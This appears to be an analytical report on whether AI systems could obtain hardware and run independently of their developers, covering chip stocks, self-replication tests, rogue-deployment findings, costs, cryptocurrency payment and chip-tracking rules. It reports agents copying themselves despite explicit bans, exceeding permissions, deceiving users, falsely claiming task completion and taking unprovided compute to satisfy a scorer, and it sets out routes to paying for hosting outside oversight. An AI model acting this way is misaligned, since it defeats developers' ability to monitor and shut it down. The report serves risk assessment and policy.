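The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's operating chips if 16 million H100e were running and 51% if 12 million were. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half, which seems right unless installation generally takes six months. Weaker language models, open-weight models run by other companies, video generation, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

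Control over chips can also change hands without the chips moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e in Tennessee, from its competitor SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 describe a single month and may already be well out of date.

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It based the estimate on customs records and included chips made in China. The figure for China may leave out some smuggled chips, since trade figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* are consistent with more than $3 billion of them. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in the United States.

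The five cloud companies held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, which left 5.8 million H100e for everyone else. SpaceXAI's two large data centres had about 0.55 million of that. If China had 10% of the world total, nearly all of it held by other companies, that accounts for another 2 million. By this rough estimate, smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and businesses in the rest of the world had about 3 million H100e between them.

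Even this remainder includes big professional operators such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Owners with a few servers each may hold 1 million H100e or a tenth of that, and no public source shows which. More people can use the chips than own them, because the cloud companies rent out much of what they own.

### One per cent of the stock

A small fraction of the world's chips is still a lot of hardware. One per cent of 20 million H100e is 200,000 H100e, or about 12% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so it would have passed 200,000 around mid-2024. The 1% is only an example, and nobody has measured how much hardware could end up under the control of unapproved AI systems.

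How many hosts this would provide depends on the chips.

| If all 200,000 H100e were | Chips | Servers of eight | Memory per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 79,000 | 9,900 | 2,160 GB |
| H100 | 200,000 | 25,000 | 640 GB |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 634,000 | 79,000 | 640 GB |
| H20 | 1.34 million | 167,000 | 768 GB |

Any of these servers could hold the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4, although the H100 and A100 servers would have little memory left for the KV cache. For the same total H100e, the number of possible hosts varies 17-fold depending on the chip, and the older, slower chips provide the most. Large companies also have the least reason to keep these older chips.

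How much work the chips could do would depend on how they are connected. The racks in the Kimi K2.6 exercise were 40% of the world's computing power, so 1% of the world total would be 2.5% of those racks. That share could produce 12.5 million tokens per second on the longest requests, enough for about 216,000 highly active agents. The same H100e scattered over thousands of rooms would produce much less, because a small host cannot serve hundreds of users each time it reads the model's weights. Scattered chips would also be useless for training a leading model, which needs the chips in one place or a few well-connected places, but they could run a very large number of copies of an existing model.

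### The stock in 2028

The following projection is a calculation, not a forecast. It starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and sales of 4 million in that year's last quarter. It assumes quarterly sales grow at either Epoch AI's October rate or its January rate, and it does not subtract retired chips.

| End of year | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
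| 2026 | 49 million H100e | 56 million H100e |
| 2027 | 123 million | 173 million |
| 2028 | 306 million | 562 million |

A two-month difference in doubling time nearly doubles the stock after three years. The slower rate fits recent sales better, and the faster one would require implausibly high spending. A B300 cost about $17,000 per H100e in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, an H100e would cost about $5,100 in 2028, and the slower projection would require around $0.9 trillion of chips in that year alone, compared with $2 trillion for the faster one. If performance per dollar improves by only 30% a year, a rate Epoch AI also uses, those totals rise to $1.4 trillion and $3 trillion. Google pays far less per H100e for its TPUs, so the true cost would be somewhat lower.

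For comparison, Epoch AI expected total spending on AI chips and data centres, including buildings, networks and power equipment, to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even the slower projection therefore assumes that investors will keep accepting very large increases in spending.

### Memory, packaging, power and money

Production could fall behind these projections if any one of three inputs runs short. An AI chip needs a processor etched on a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to pass between them at full speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for component supply compares how much of each input AI chips use with how much the world makes, based on TSMC's revenue, reports of packaging capacity, and memory makers' disclosures.

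Memory has become the most expensive part of AI chips, making up nearly two-thirds of their component cost in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 100 extra gigabytes in a B300 add about $6,000 to its price over a B200. A shortage of memory would limit hosting more than a shortage of processors, because memory determines whether a model fits at all.

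Electricity is the next constraint. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the chips sold by then required over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI computing's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Including overheads, a B300 needs about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the 306 million H100e of the slower projection would draw about 340 gigawatts. Later chips will need less power for the same arithmetic, but they would have to be several times as efficient to keep the total below 100 gigawatts.

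Cloud companies may run short of money before they run short of power. The large ones have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or find other investors to keep growing.

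### More chips in fewer hands

Growth in the stock of AI chips and the concentration of ownership in a few companies seem to have opposite effects on whether AI systems could run independently of their developers. A larger stock means more hardware that could end up somewhere unapproved, while a larger share for a few companies leaves less for everyone else. In March 2024, owners other than the five cloud companies held 37% of a stock of about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 0.9 million. By the end of 2025 their share had fallen to 29%, but their holdings had grown about sixfold, to 5.8 million H100e.

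If the stock reaches 306 million H100e in 2028, the five companies would have to own 98% of it to keep the amount held by everyone else at 5.8 million. If they owned 90%, everyone else would have 31 million, more than the entire stock of 2025. For someone who worries that a few copies of a capable model could always find a machine to run on, growth in the stock therefore matters much more than how concentrated its ownership is.

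Concentration matters more for how powerful those copies could become compared with the leading companies. Epoch AI considered a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects such concentration sooner. According to The Signal, a newsletter that summarised an interview with him, he predicts that the two will hold most of the world's usable computing power by 2028, because they earn more from each chip than anyone else and can outbid other customers. The prediction depends on their revenue continuing to grow very fast, which is uncertain.

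AI chips are also becoming concentrated in larger data centres. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than total sales have grown. The operator of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips has staff, monitoring software and a strong financial interest in knowing what each chip is doing. More sites like this therefore add few places where an AI system could run unnoticed for long, though an intruder would have powerful hardware until it was discovered.

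Existing data don't show how much hardware is outside large, closely watched sites, which is the estimate that matters. Epoch AI's ownership figures separate the biggest companies from everyone else, so CoreWeave falls in the same category as a small business with one server. A useful annual count would sort groups of connected chips by total memory, for instance above 640 gigabytes and above 2,000, and by the size of the owner. Cloud companies and server makers have most of the necessary records.

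Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024, enough for more than 330,000 eight-chip servers. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so their first owners will be replacing them between 2027 and 2030. If the large companies scrap these servers or run them until they fail, the number of small hosts could stay fairly flat while total computing power grows rapidly. If they sell even a third, more than 100,000 servers that can hold a model like Mistral Large 4 will pass to new owners within a few years. Resale volumes by type of buyer would show which is happening.

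## Whether an AI system could obtain hardware and pay for it

Even if 100,000 used servers came on the market, they would help an AI system only if it could obtain one, install a copy of itself there and keep paying the bills. Researchers know most about installation, because they can test it on machines they control. They know much less about whether an AI system could earn the money.

### Copying onto machines the testers supplied

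*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts and stops copies of a service. The testers sent the agent more requests than it could handle and told it to bring its queue and response time back to healthy levels. They gave it a manual for the cluster and enough access to change the number of copies, but did not tell it that more copies would solve the problem.

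The lab ran ten trials with each of 18 models, and tested three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ten of the resulting 21 versions, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, started at least one copy in every trial. Three versions never started a copy, and two of those were very small models.

These rates mostly measure skill at ordinary system administration. A human engineer would also add copies to an overloaded service, and Kubernetes is designed to make that easy. More worryingly, three versions, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, started more copies than the task needed in every trial, while the Claude models never started more than it needed.

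The lab then repeated the test with four of the models and told them they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself every time, and Qwen3 32B did so in nine trials out of ten. Shanghai AI Lab calls Sonnet 4's behaviour conservative because it never made more copies than necessary. But it made them despite an explicit ban, which suggests that instructions alone may not be enough to limit copying. However, the ban conflicted with the task, since an agent can hardly relieve an overloaded service without using more resources.

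In another variation, the testers also told agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. o4-mini broke the rule in 30% of trials, up from 20%. The lab suggests that pressure to survive made the model more willing to do so, but with ten trials the difference is only one trial, which could easily be chance.

### Copying under threat of shutdown

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder. An automated process kept removing copies of the agent's service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding copies to the existing group did not help for long because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group on the same cluster. The table shows results for eight of the 21 versions.

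| Model | Overload test: made a copy | Shutdown test: made a copy | Shutdown test: set up a separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 80% | 0% |
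| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eighteen of the 21 versions made a copy in at least one trial, but only seven ever set up a separate group. Qwen2.5 72B passed every trial of the overload test but failed every trial of this one. In one trial, it enlarged the old group again each time the group shrank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes set up a working replacement, noticed that the old group was still shrinking, and built another, unnecessary replacement.

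All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, although Liu and colleagues used newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, elsewhere in the report. Agents from late 2026 would probably do much better, because the task is short and an agent can immediately check whether it has succeeded.

Liu and colleagues conclude that threats to survival fundamentally change how models behave, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 0% to 70%. The comparison is doubtful. In the 2025 edition, the model scored zero only when the testers had banned it from using cluster resources. Without the ban or any threat, it completed the task in every trial. The 2026 instructions didn't include the ban, which could explain the rise just as well as the threat.

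### What the supplied machines leave untested

Every copy in both editions ran on one cluster, whose operator could have deleted them all, so no agent came closer to hosting independence by copying itself. The agents also didn't have to find a seller, pay for anything or deal with someone who was actively looking for them.

When an agent used a closed model, its copy contained only the scaffolding, not the model. The lab ran these agents on machines without accelerators, and each agent reached its model through the developer's API. Anthropic could therefore have cut off a "copy" of Claude together with the original.

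The open-weight models ran on supplied accelerators, but it is unclear how complete some of the copies were. Shanghai AI Lab lists four chips with 80 gigabytes each for every instance, or 320 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters by the lab's count, so its weights would need about 340 gigabytes even if compressed to 4 bits each. Either this model used more hardware than the lab listed, the testers compressed it further, or the new copies relied on weights hosted elsewhere. For a model of this size, loading the weights onto new hardware is the hard part, and a count of new service instances would not show whether an agent had done it.

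### Testing the steps separately

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more of the steps, including getting money and hardware. Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 tasks covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there, and keeping access to it. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial companies require.

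AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine. AISI stresses that the tasks are simplified and that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

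Results from April 2025 support the same conclusion. AISI tested seven leading models and found them good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. None could do every part of the process. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when AISI used only the hardest variants.

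That score counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would have about an even chance of passing. This is a fair measure for some steps, such as renting a server, where a failed attempt does little harm and the agent can try another provider. It greatly overstates an agent's chances on steps that allow only one attempt. If an agent has one chance to convince a suspicious provider that it is a legitimate customer, the relevant measure is its success rate on a single attempt.

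In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete all four stages in order. If it had a 60% chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, it would succeed about 13% of the time. The figure for the models of 2025 was probably lower, since they were weakest at the later stages. Retries would raise the success rate, but each failure would give a provider another chance to notice something odd.

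According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute reported along with these results that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Its testers had told the models what to do. In the Shanghai overload test, however, the agents chose to copy themselves to finish a different job. An AI system might likewise spread because more hardware helps it complete an assignment, without any concern for its own survival.

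### Running on the company's own machines

The most direct evidence about real conditions comes from a study METR did in February and March 2026. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information on how the companies used them. The study tested whether agents could start what METR calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

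METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal deployment of this kind, but that they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months, so its judgement of whether a deployment would survive may already be out of date.

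A minimal deployment is roughly one running copy of a leading model, which is small but not trivial, according to Wiblin (2026), who presented the 80,000 Hours broadcast about METR's findings. An agent at one of these companies can often use whatever its human user can, including the tools for starting jobs on the company's cloud machines. The company is already paying for the hardware, so the agent doesn't need an identity, a payment method or customers.

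The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found weaknesses in its monitoring, but thought current models would have great difficulty exploiting them. He estimated that a misbehaving system would be caught within days, or weeks at most. An agent that used a server with eight B200 chips unnoticed for two weeks would still get about $21,000 worth of computing, based on the July 2026 rental price of about $1,500 a day for the eight chips.

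An AI system could not easily take its own weights elsewhere. According to Wiblin, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. He knew of no such protection at Meta or xAI. If a system were running covertly on its developer's hardware, it would stop when the developer found it. But if it had already copied its weights outside the company, it could start again on another machine, provided it could pay for one.

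As for motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their users or went beyond what the users had allowed, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken drastic steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Wiblin thinks extra computing power is tempting simply because agents usually work within a limit on it and fail if they run out before the task is done.

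In one example he gives, a tester told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with the help of an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, but the account for that model had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 reasoned that the scorer would check only the final output. It searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that one instead. It obtained computing power that the tester had not provided, without paying and apparently without an identity check. This was still far from hosting independence, because Opus 4.6 itself kept running on its usual servers and the stranger offering the free model could have withdrawn it at any moment.

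### The monthly bill

A system that leaves the company's machines has to pay its own way, unless it steals computing power or finds a sponsor. The cost of renting is

**monthly cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × 720 hours**

Renting eight H100s for 30 days at $2.50 an hour each, a plausible price before the shortage of 2026, would cost $14,400. A 40% price rise, like the one SemiAnalysis reported, would bring the total to about $20,000. Eight B200s at the July 2026 price of $7.80 an hour each would cost about $45,000 for the same period.

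| Arrangement | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|
| Gaming computer, owned | about $170 |
| Buying inference, 5 million tokens of output a day | $2,250 |
| Eight H100s at $2.50 | $14,400 |
| Eight H100s at $3.50 | $20,160 |
| Eight B200s at $7.80 | $44,928 |

The first row assumes a $3,000 computer that lasts three years and draws 600 watts, with electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The second uses Bollinger and colleagues' estimate of $75 a day for a highly active agent.

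A single agent therefore pays far less if it buys inference than if it rents a whole server. An agent built on an open-weight model could buy inference and still be hosted independently of the model's developer, because many companies sell access to such models and the developer cannot switch off their servers. A stolen copy of a closed model could not do this, since no reputable provider would offer it. It would need its own server, at 6 to 20 times the price, and would have to find enough work to use the server's full capacity.

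A few hours of human-quality work a month would pay for the gaming computer. If a model that fits on a gaming card could reliably do even simple paid jobs, money would barely constrain it. The larger the model, the more it would need a steady and substantial income to keep running.

An AI system that spends more than it earns can run only until its savings are gone. Dividing its savings by its hourly shortfall gives the number of hours it has left. With $5,000 and no income, it could rent eight H100s at $2.50 an hour each for about ten days, or eight B200s for a little over three. If it earned $15 an hour and spent $20 an hour on the H100s, the same $5,000 would last about six weeks.

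Growth is also slow unless the profit margin is wide. If the system earned $25 an hour from a server that costs $20 an hour, it would take 120 days to save a month's rent for a second server. Segerie's exponential growth would then start with a doubling time of about four months, and the system would have to avoid any large refund, price rise or closed account during that time. If it earned $60 an hour, it could add the second server after 15 days.

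### What agents earn

Wiblin describes the best test of earning power so far. Testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told it to make as much money as possible. It earned $0 in four runs. Renting eight B200s for those four days would have cost almost $6,000, so an agent that also had to rent its own server would have run out of money before the test ended.

Four failures are weak evidence about what is possible. If Opus 4.7 could succeed in half of all such runs, four in a row would still fail about 6% of the time. Four days is also a short time to start a business, and a skilled freelancer with no reputation or contacts might well earn nothing in that time. But the result does make it unlikely that Opus 4.7 could reliably support itself from scratch, which Segerie's scenario requires.

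Wiblin also describes how the company Andon Labs had an AI system manage a shop in San Francisco. The system ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes forced the shop to close for three days. An AI system trying to pay for servers would be unlikely to open a shop, but it would need to handle stock, staff or suppliers to do more than sell text and code.

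Both failures fit METR's wider findings. METR reports that agents can finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check, but that they are much weaker at tasks that require strategic judgement. Paid work includes many tasks of the first kind, but someone also has to find customers, agree on what to deliver, set prices and decide which jobs to refuse. A self-supporting system would have no employer to make those decisions, although it might be able to leave many of them to a freelance website.

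Dishonesty would also cost it money. In one programming test that Wiblin cites, GPT-5.5 claimed in 29% of samples to have completed a task that was impossible. A developer can tolerate this because it isn't billed for the work, but a customer who has paid for software that doesn't work will ask for a refund and leave a bad review, and a platform may close the agent's account after a few complaints. An agent that does 70% of its jobs well could therefore earn much less than 70% of what a reliable worker earns.

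A server running many tasks at once needs little income from each. If it ran 384 sessions at once, as SemiAnalysis' B300 server did, and cost $62.40 an hour, the B200 server's price, each session would have to earn only 16 cents an hour to cover that cost. With ten paying tasks at a time, each would have to earn $6.24 an hour. That is still well below what a competent programmer charges, so an agent that could find ten steady customers for programming work would have a healthy profit margin.

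Lawful competitors could still erode that margin, and they can also sign contracts, advertise and sue customers who don't pay. Selling inference directly would be simpler but even less promising, because a small newcomer that pays higher rent and has idle hours would probably lose money on every token.

The lack of income therefore seems due more to the limits of today's agents than to a basic economic barrier. The hardware costs little compared with the value of the skilled work a model could do on it. The agents in these tests could not turn their skills into payments, but a modest improvement in judgement and reliability could quickly change that.

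### Renting without a legal identity

An AI system with money would still need to find someone willing to rent it hardware. Large cloud companies rent out accelerators, as do smaller firms that specialise in AI and marketplaces where owners list spare machines. Some check their customers more strictly than others. The renter in the 2024 forum discussion faced no check, but that is a single case from a time when chips were easier to get. Some governments have also considered legally requiring providers to identify their customers.

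*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that AI agents have no birth certificate, passport or tax number, so they cannot open a bank account, sign a binding contract or register a business. A person could set up a company for an agent to run, but the company would still have human directors or owners. Every payment depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the account or the cryptographic keys.

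Obtaining and paying for hardware may be less of a barrier than it seems, because a seller often sees only an account that pays on time. AISI found that models did relatively well at simplified versions of the tasks for obtaining computing power. That result may not carry over to real providers, which lose money to fraud and so have reason to keep improving their checks. An agent that passes the checks once may also lose its server months later, if a payment fails or someone reviews the account.

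A willing human could remove most of the difficulty by opening the accounts, passing the checks and letting the agent pay the bills from its earnings. The agent would be financially independent in the sense that nobody subsidised it, but the account holder could end the arrangement with one email to the provider. If the agent had several account holders who did not know about each other, none of them could end the whole arrangement alone.

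### Paying with cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency could let an AI system pay for hardware without using a bank. A person or program can own it with only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any computer can generate, and doesn't need a bank's approval. Xu wants to build an economy on this, in which agents hold their own money, hire each other and pay for their own hardware.

Under this proposal, owners of GPUs would register them on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls, and list their prices. Agents would bid for GPU time with funds from their own wallets. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds and releases money according to fixed rules, would match agents with GPUs and handle payment. Agents would buy electricity in a similar way, with meters reporting how much they used. An agent that earned more than it spent could maintain itself with no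 human handling its money.

Xu also argues that agents' purchases are so small that they need a new payment system. A card company may charge 30 cents plus a percentage for each transaction, which is impractical for an agent that pays a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model. Some newer blockchain systems charge only fractions of a cent. Lower fees matter for agents that constantly buy tiny services from each other, but much less for hosting, because a server costs hundreds or thousands of dollars a day and a 30-cent fee adds little to that.

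The proposal relies partly on cryptocurrencies, wallets and smart contracts, which all work today. AISI had already found in April 2025 that models could handle cryptocurrency transactions in its tests. Xu writes that current agents cannot own assets or receive payments directly. This is true in law, but in practice a program that holds a wallet's keys can already spend the money in it. The rest of the proposal is a design, and the paper does not report an agent that has earned cryptocurrency, rented a GPU with it and kept itself running.

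Several parts of the design would be hard to build. In Xu's example, one agent hires another, and the contract pays out when it receives a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. That is reasonable for a calculation that a computer can verify, but it wouldn't work for a logo, a translation or legal research. A person has to decide whether those are good enough, as with much of the work that pays well.

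Xu proposes letting agents borrow against their reputation, which they would lose if they failed to repay. But an agent can generate a new identity at any time, so losing a reputation is a penalty only for an agent that has spent a long time building one. Lenders would therefore have good reason to refuse newcomers, including a system that had just left its developer.

The greatest weakness is that the owner of a rented server can unplug it, and the smart contract can at most return the unspent payment. The owner might also copy the weights. Xu suggests chips with protected areas that hide data even from the machine's owner, which would help against copying but would not stop anyone from turning the machine off. An agent that paid in cryptocurrency would depend less on banks, but just as much on whoever hosted its hardware.

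Cryptocurrency could matter most by helping an AI agent spread the risk of losing its servers. If many small owners accepted payment without asking who the customer was, an agent could rent servers from dozens of them and replace any it lost. It is unknown whether enough of these owners have large enough groups of chips to run a capable model. A single gaming card is easy to rent out this way, but an eight-chip server is a large investment, and its owner will usually prefer customers who sign contracts.

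### A test of financial independence

No agent has yet been shown to pay its own hosting bill for months. Testers could check whether one can by giving it an open-weight model and a starting balance equal to one month's costs. The agent would have to find paid work, rent or buy its hardware, and keep both going without further money or advice from the testers. The testers would stay legally responsible for the agent and keep a working off switch. This wouldn't invalidate the result, because an agent can be financially independent even if someone else controls its hosting.

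The testers should count income only after subtracting hardware costs, fees, refunds and taxes. They should also exclude customers who bought something because they had heard about the experiment, since an anonymous system would not attract those buyers. A six-month test would be long enough for prices to change and early customers to leave. At some point the testers should cancel the agent's server without warning to see whether it can move to another, because a system that can pay for a server but cannot move will stop running if its provider ends the service.

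It would help to run two versions of the test. In one, a human would open any account the agent asked for but do nothing else. In the other, the agent would have to deal with sellers itself and truthfully tell them it was an AI system. If agents made money only in the first version, identity checks would be the main obstacle. If they failed in both, the obstacle would be earning money, and stricter checks would add little protection for now.

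One success would show that financial independence is possible, but it would take many failures to be reassuring. Testers would need 29 failed runs without a success to be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 10%. With eight B200s each, 29 six-month runs would cost up to $7.8 million in rent if the agents earned nothing and the testers made an exception and paid to keep them running. The same number of runs on gaming computers would cost about $30,000, so it would be sensible to start with small models on those and move to larger models once the agents began to cover their costs.

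## Whether chips can be tracked and restricted

An AI system that had money and a working copy of itself would still have to get hardware from someone, and governments can regulate the companies that sell or rent it. Most existing rules are American, because American companies design most advanced AI chips. The US government wrote these rules to keep the chips from China and a few other countries, not from AI systems. They still matter here because a record of where each chip is and who uses it would also help people looking for an unapproved system.

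| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for exporting advanced chips | Law, extended in November 2026 |
| Checking large cloud customers for links to restricted countries | Law since 19 November 2026 |
| Location or inventory checks on exported chips | In a bill close to passage; Nvidia has announced its own requirement for some customers |
| Shutdown by the data centre's operator | Already possible, but the chip rules do not require it for unapproved AI systems |
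| Chips that someone can disable remotely | Research idea |

### Export licences and sales records

Sending advanced AI chips to a restricted destination requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls. The application creates a record of the buyer and the destination. BIS's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

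The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also regulates chip factories. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January, covers companies that make and package chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a factory must presume an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list, and that the November rule leaves fewer ways around that presumption. Since TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, governments probably have the most control at the factory, where an unknown customer would find it very hard to order new chips.

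A licence covers a sale, however, and BIS learns little from it about what happens to the chip afterwards. A company does not need an export licence to sell a used server to another company in the same American city.

The November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS never enforced that earlier rule, so the removal changes little in practice, but it leaves US export policy relying on hardware controls.

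### What smuggling shows about tracking

Smuggling is the best available test of how well these records work. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally, sends them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

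Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates rest on indirect evidence such as court cases, sellers' claims and trade data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published an estimate in 2025. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* gives CNAS's central estimate as about 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024. That would be 6% of China's inference capacity and 10% of its training capacity, but the higher estimates are 30% and 40%, respectively.

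The central estimate of 140,000 chips is about 5% of the roughly 2.7 million H100s and H200s Nvidia sold in 2024. Other evidence suggests the estimate is the right order of magnitude. A *Financial Times* investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 33,000 to 45,000 chips, or 130,000 to 180,000 a year if the trade continued at that pace. The true number would be lower if the $1 billion reflects black-market prices or includes the rest of the servers.

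In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At $30,000 each, that would be about 83,000 chips, though some of the money probably paid for other equipment. If the charges are true, sales records did not prevent a diversion more than half as large as the CNAS estimate for a whole year.

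A 5% leak is small if the aim is to stop China from matching American computing power, and China has only about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022. But 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 eight-chip servers, and an unapproved system may need only one server. The smuggling figures support both Wijk's claim that governments cannot keep every chip from a determined buyer and his critic's claim that they can keep that buyer far behind the leading companies.

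Chip smugglers are an imperfect comparison for AI systems. Smugglers have companies, warehouses and staff, and their customers are in a country whose government does not enforce American rules. An AI system would need people to do much of the same work, and if it ran in a country whose government wanted to find it, the local police would also be looking for it.

### Chips that report their location

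Location checks could show where a chip goes after its sale. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which sends back a reply that cryptographically proves its identity. The server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply sets a limit on the distance:

**distance ≤ round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

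Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply reaches a server over fibre one millisecond after the server's request must be within 100 kilometres of that server. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip could be far away or nearby on a slow connection. Replies to several landmark servers narrow down the chip's location.

Researchers have demonstrated location verification with H100s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres, so a location check alone could not identify a particular office. A chip that stopped replying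 would be suspicious, but it might just be broken or in storage.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software runs on the server and sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the newer two generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia also plans physical inspections. It has given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalties.

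Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if they were all B300s, 100,000 would equal only 250,000 H100 equivalents, or about 0.6% of a world stock of around 40 million. TecnoAndroid also points out that knowing where a chip is does not show who is using its computing power. If an AI system were running on a rented server, the chip would be in the correct location and nothing would look unusual.

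### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement for exported chips, and in early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

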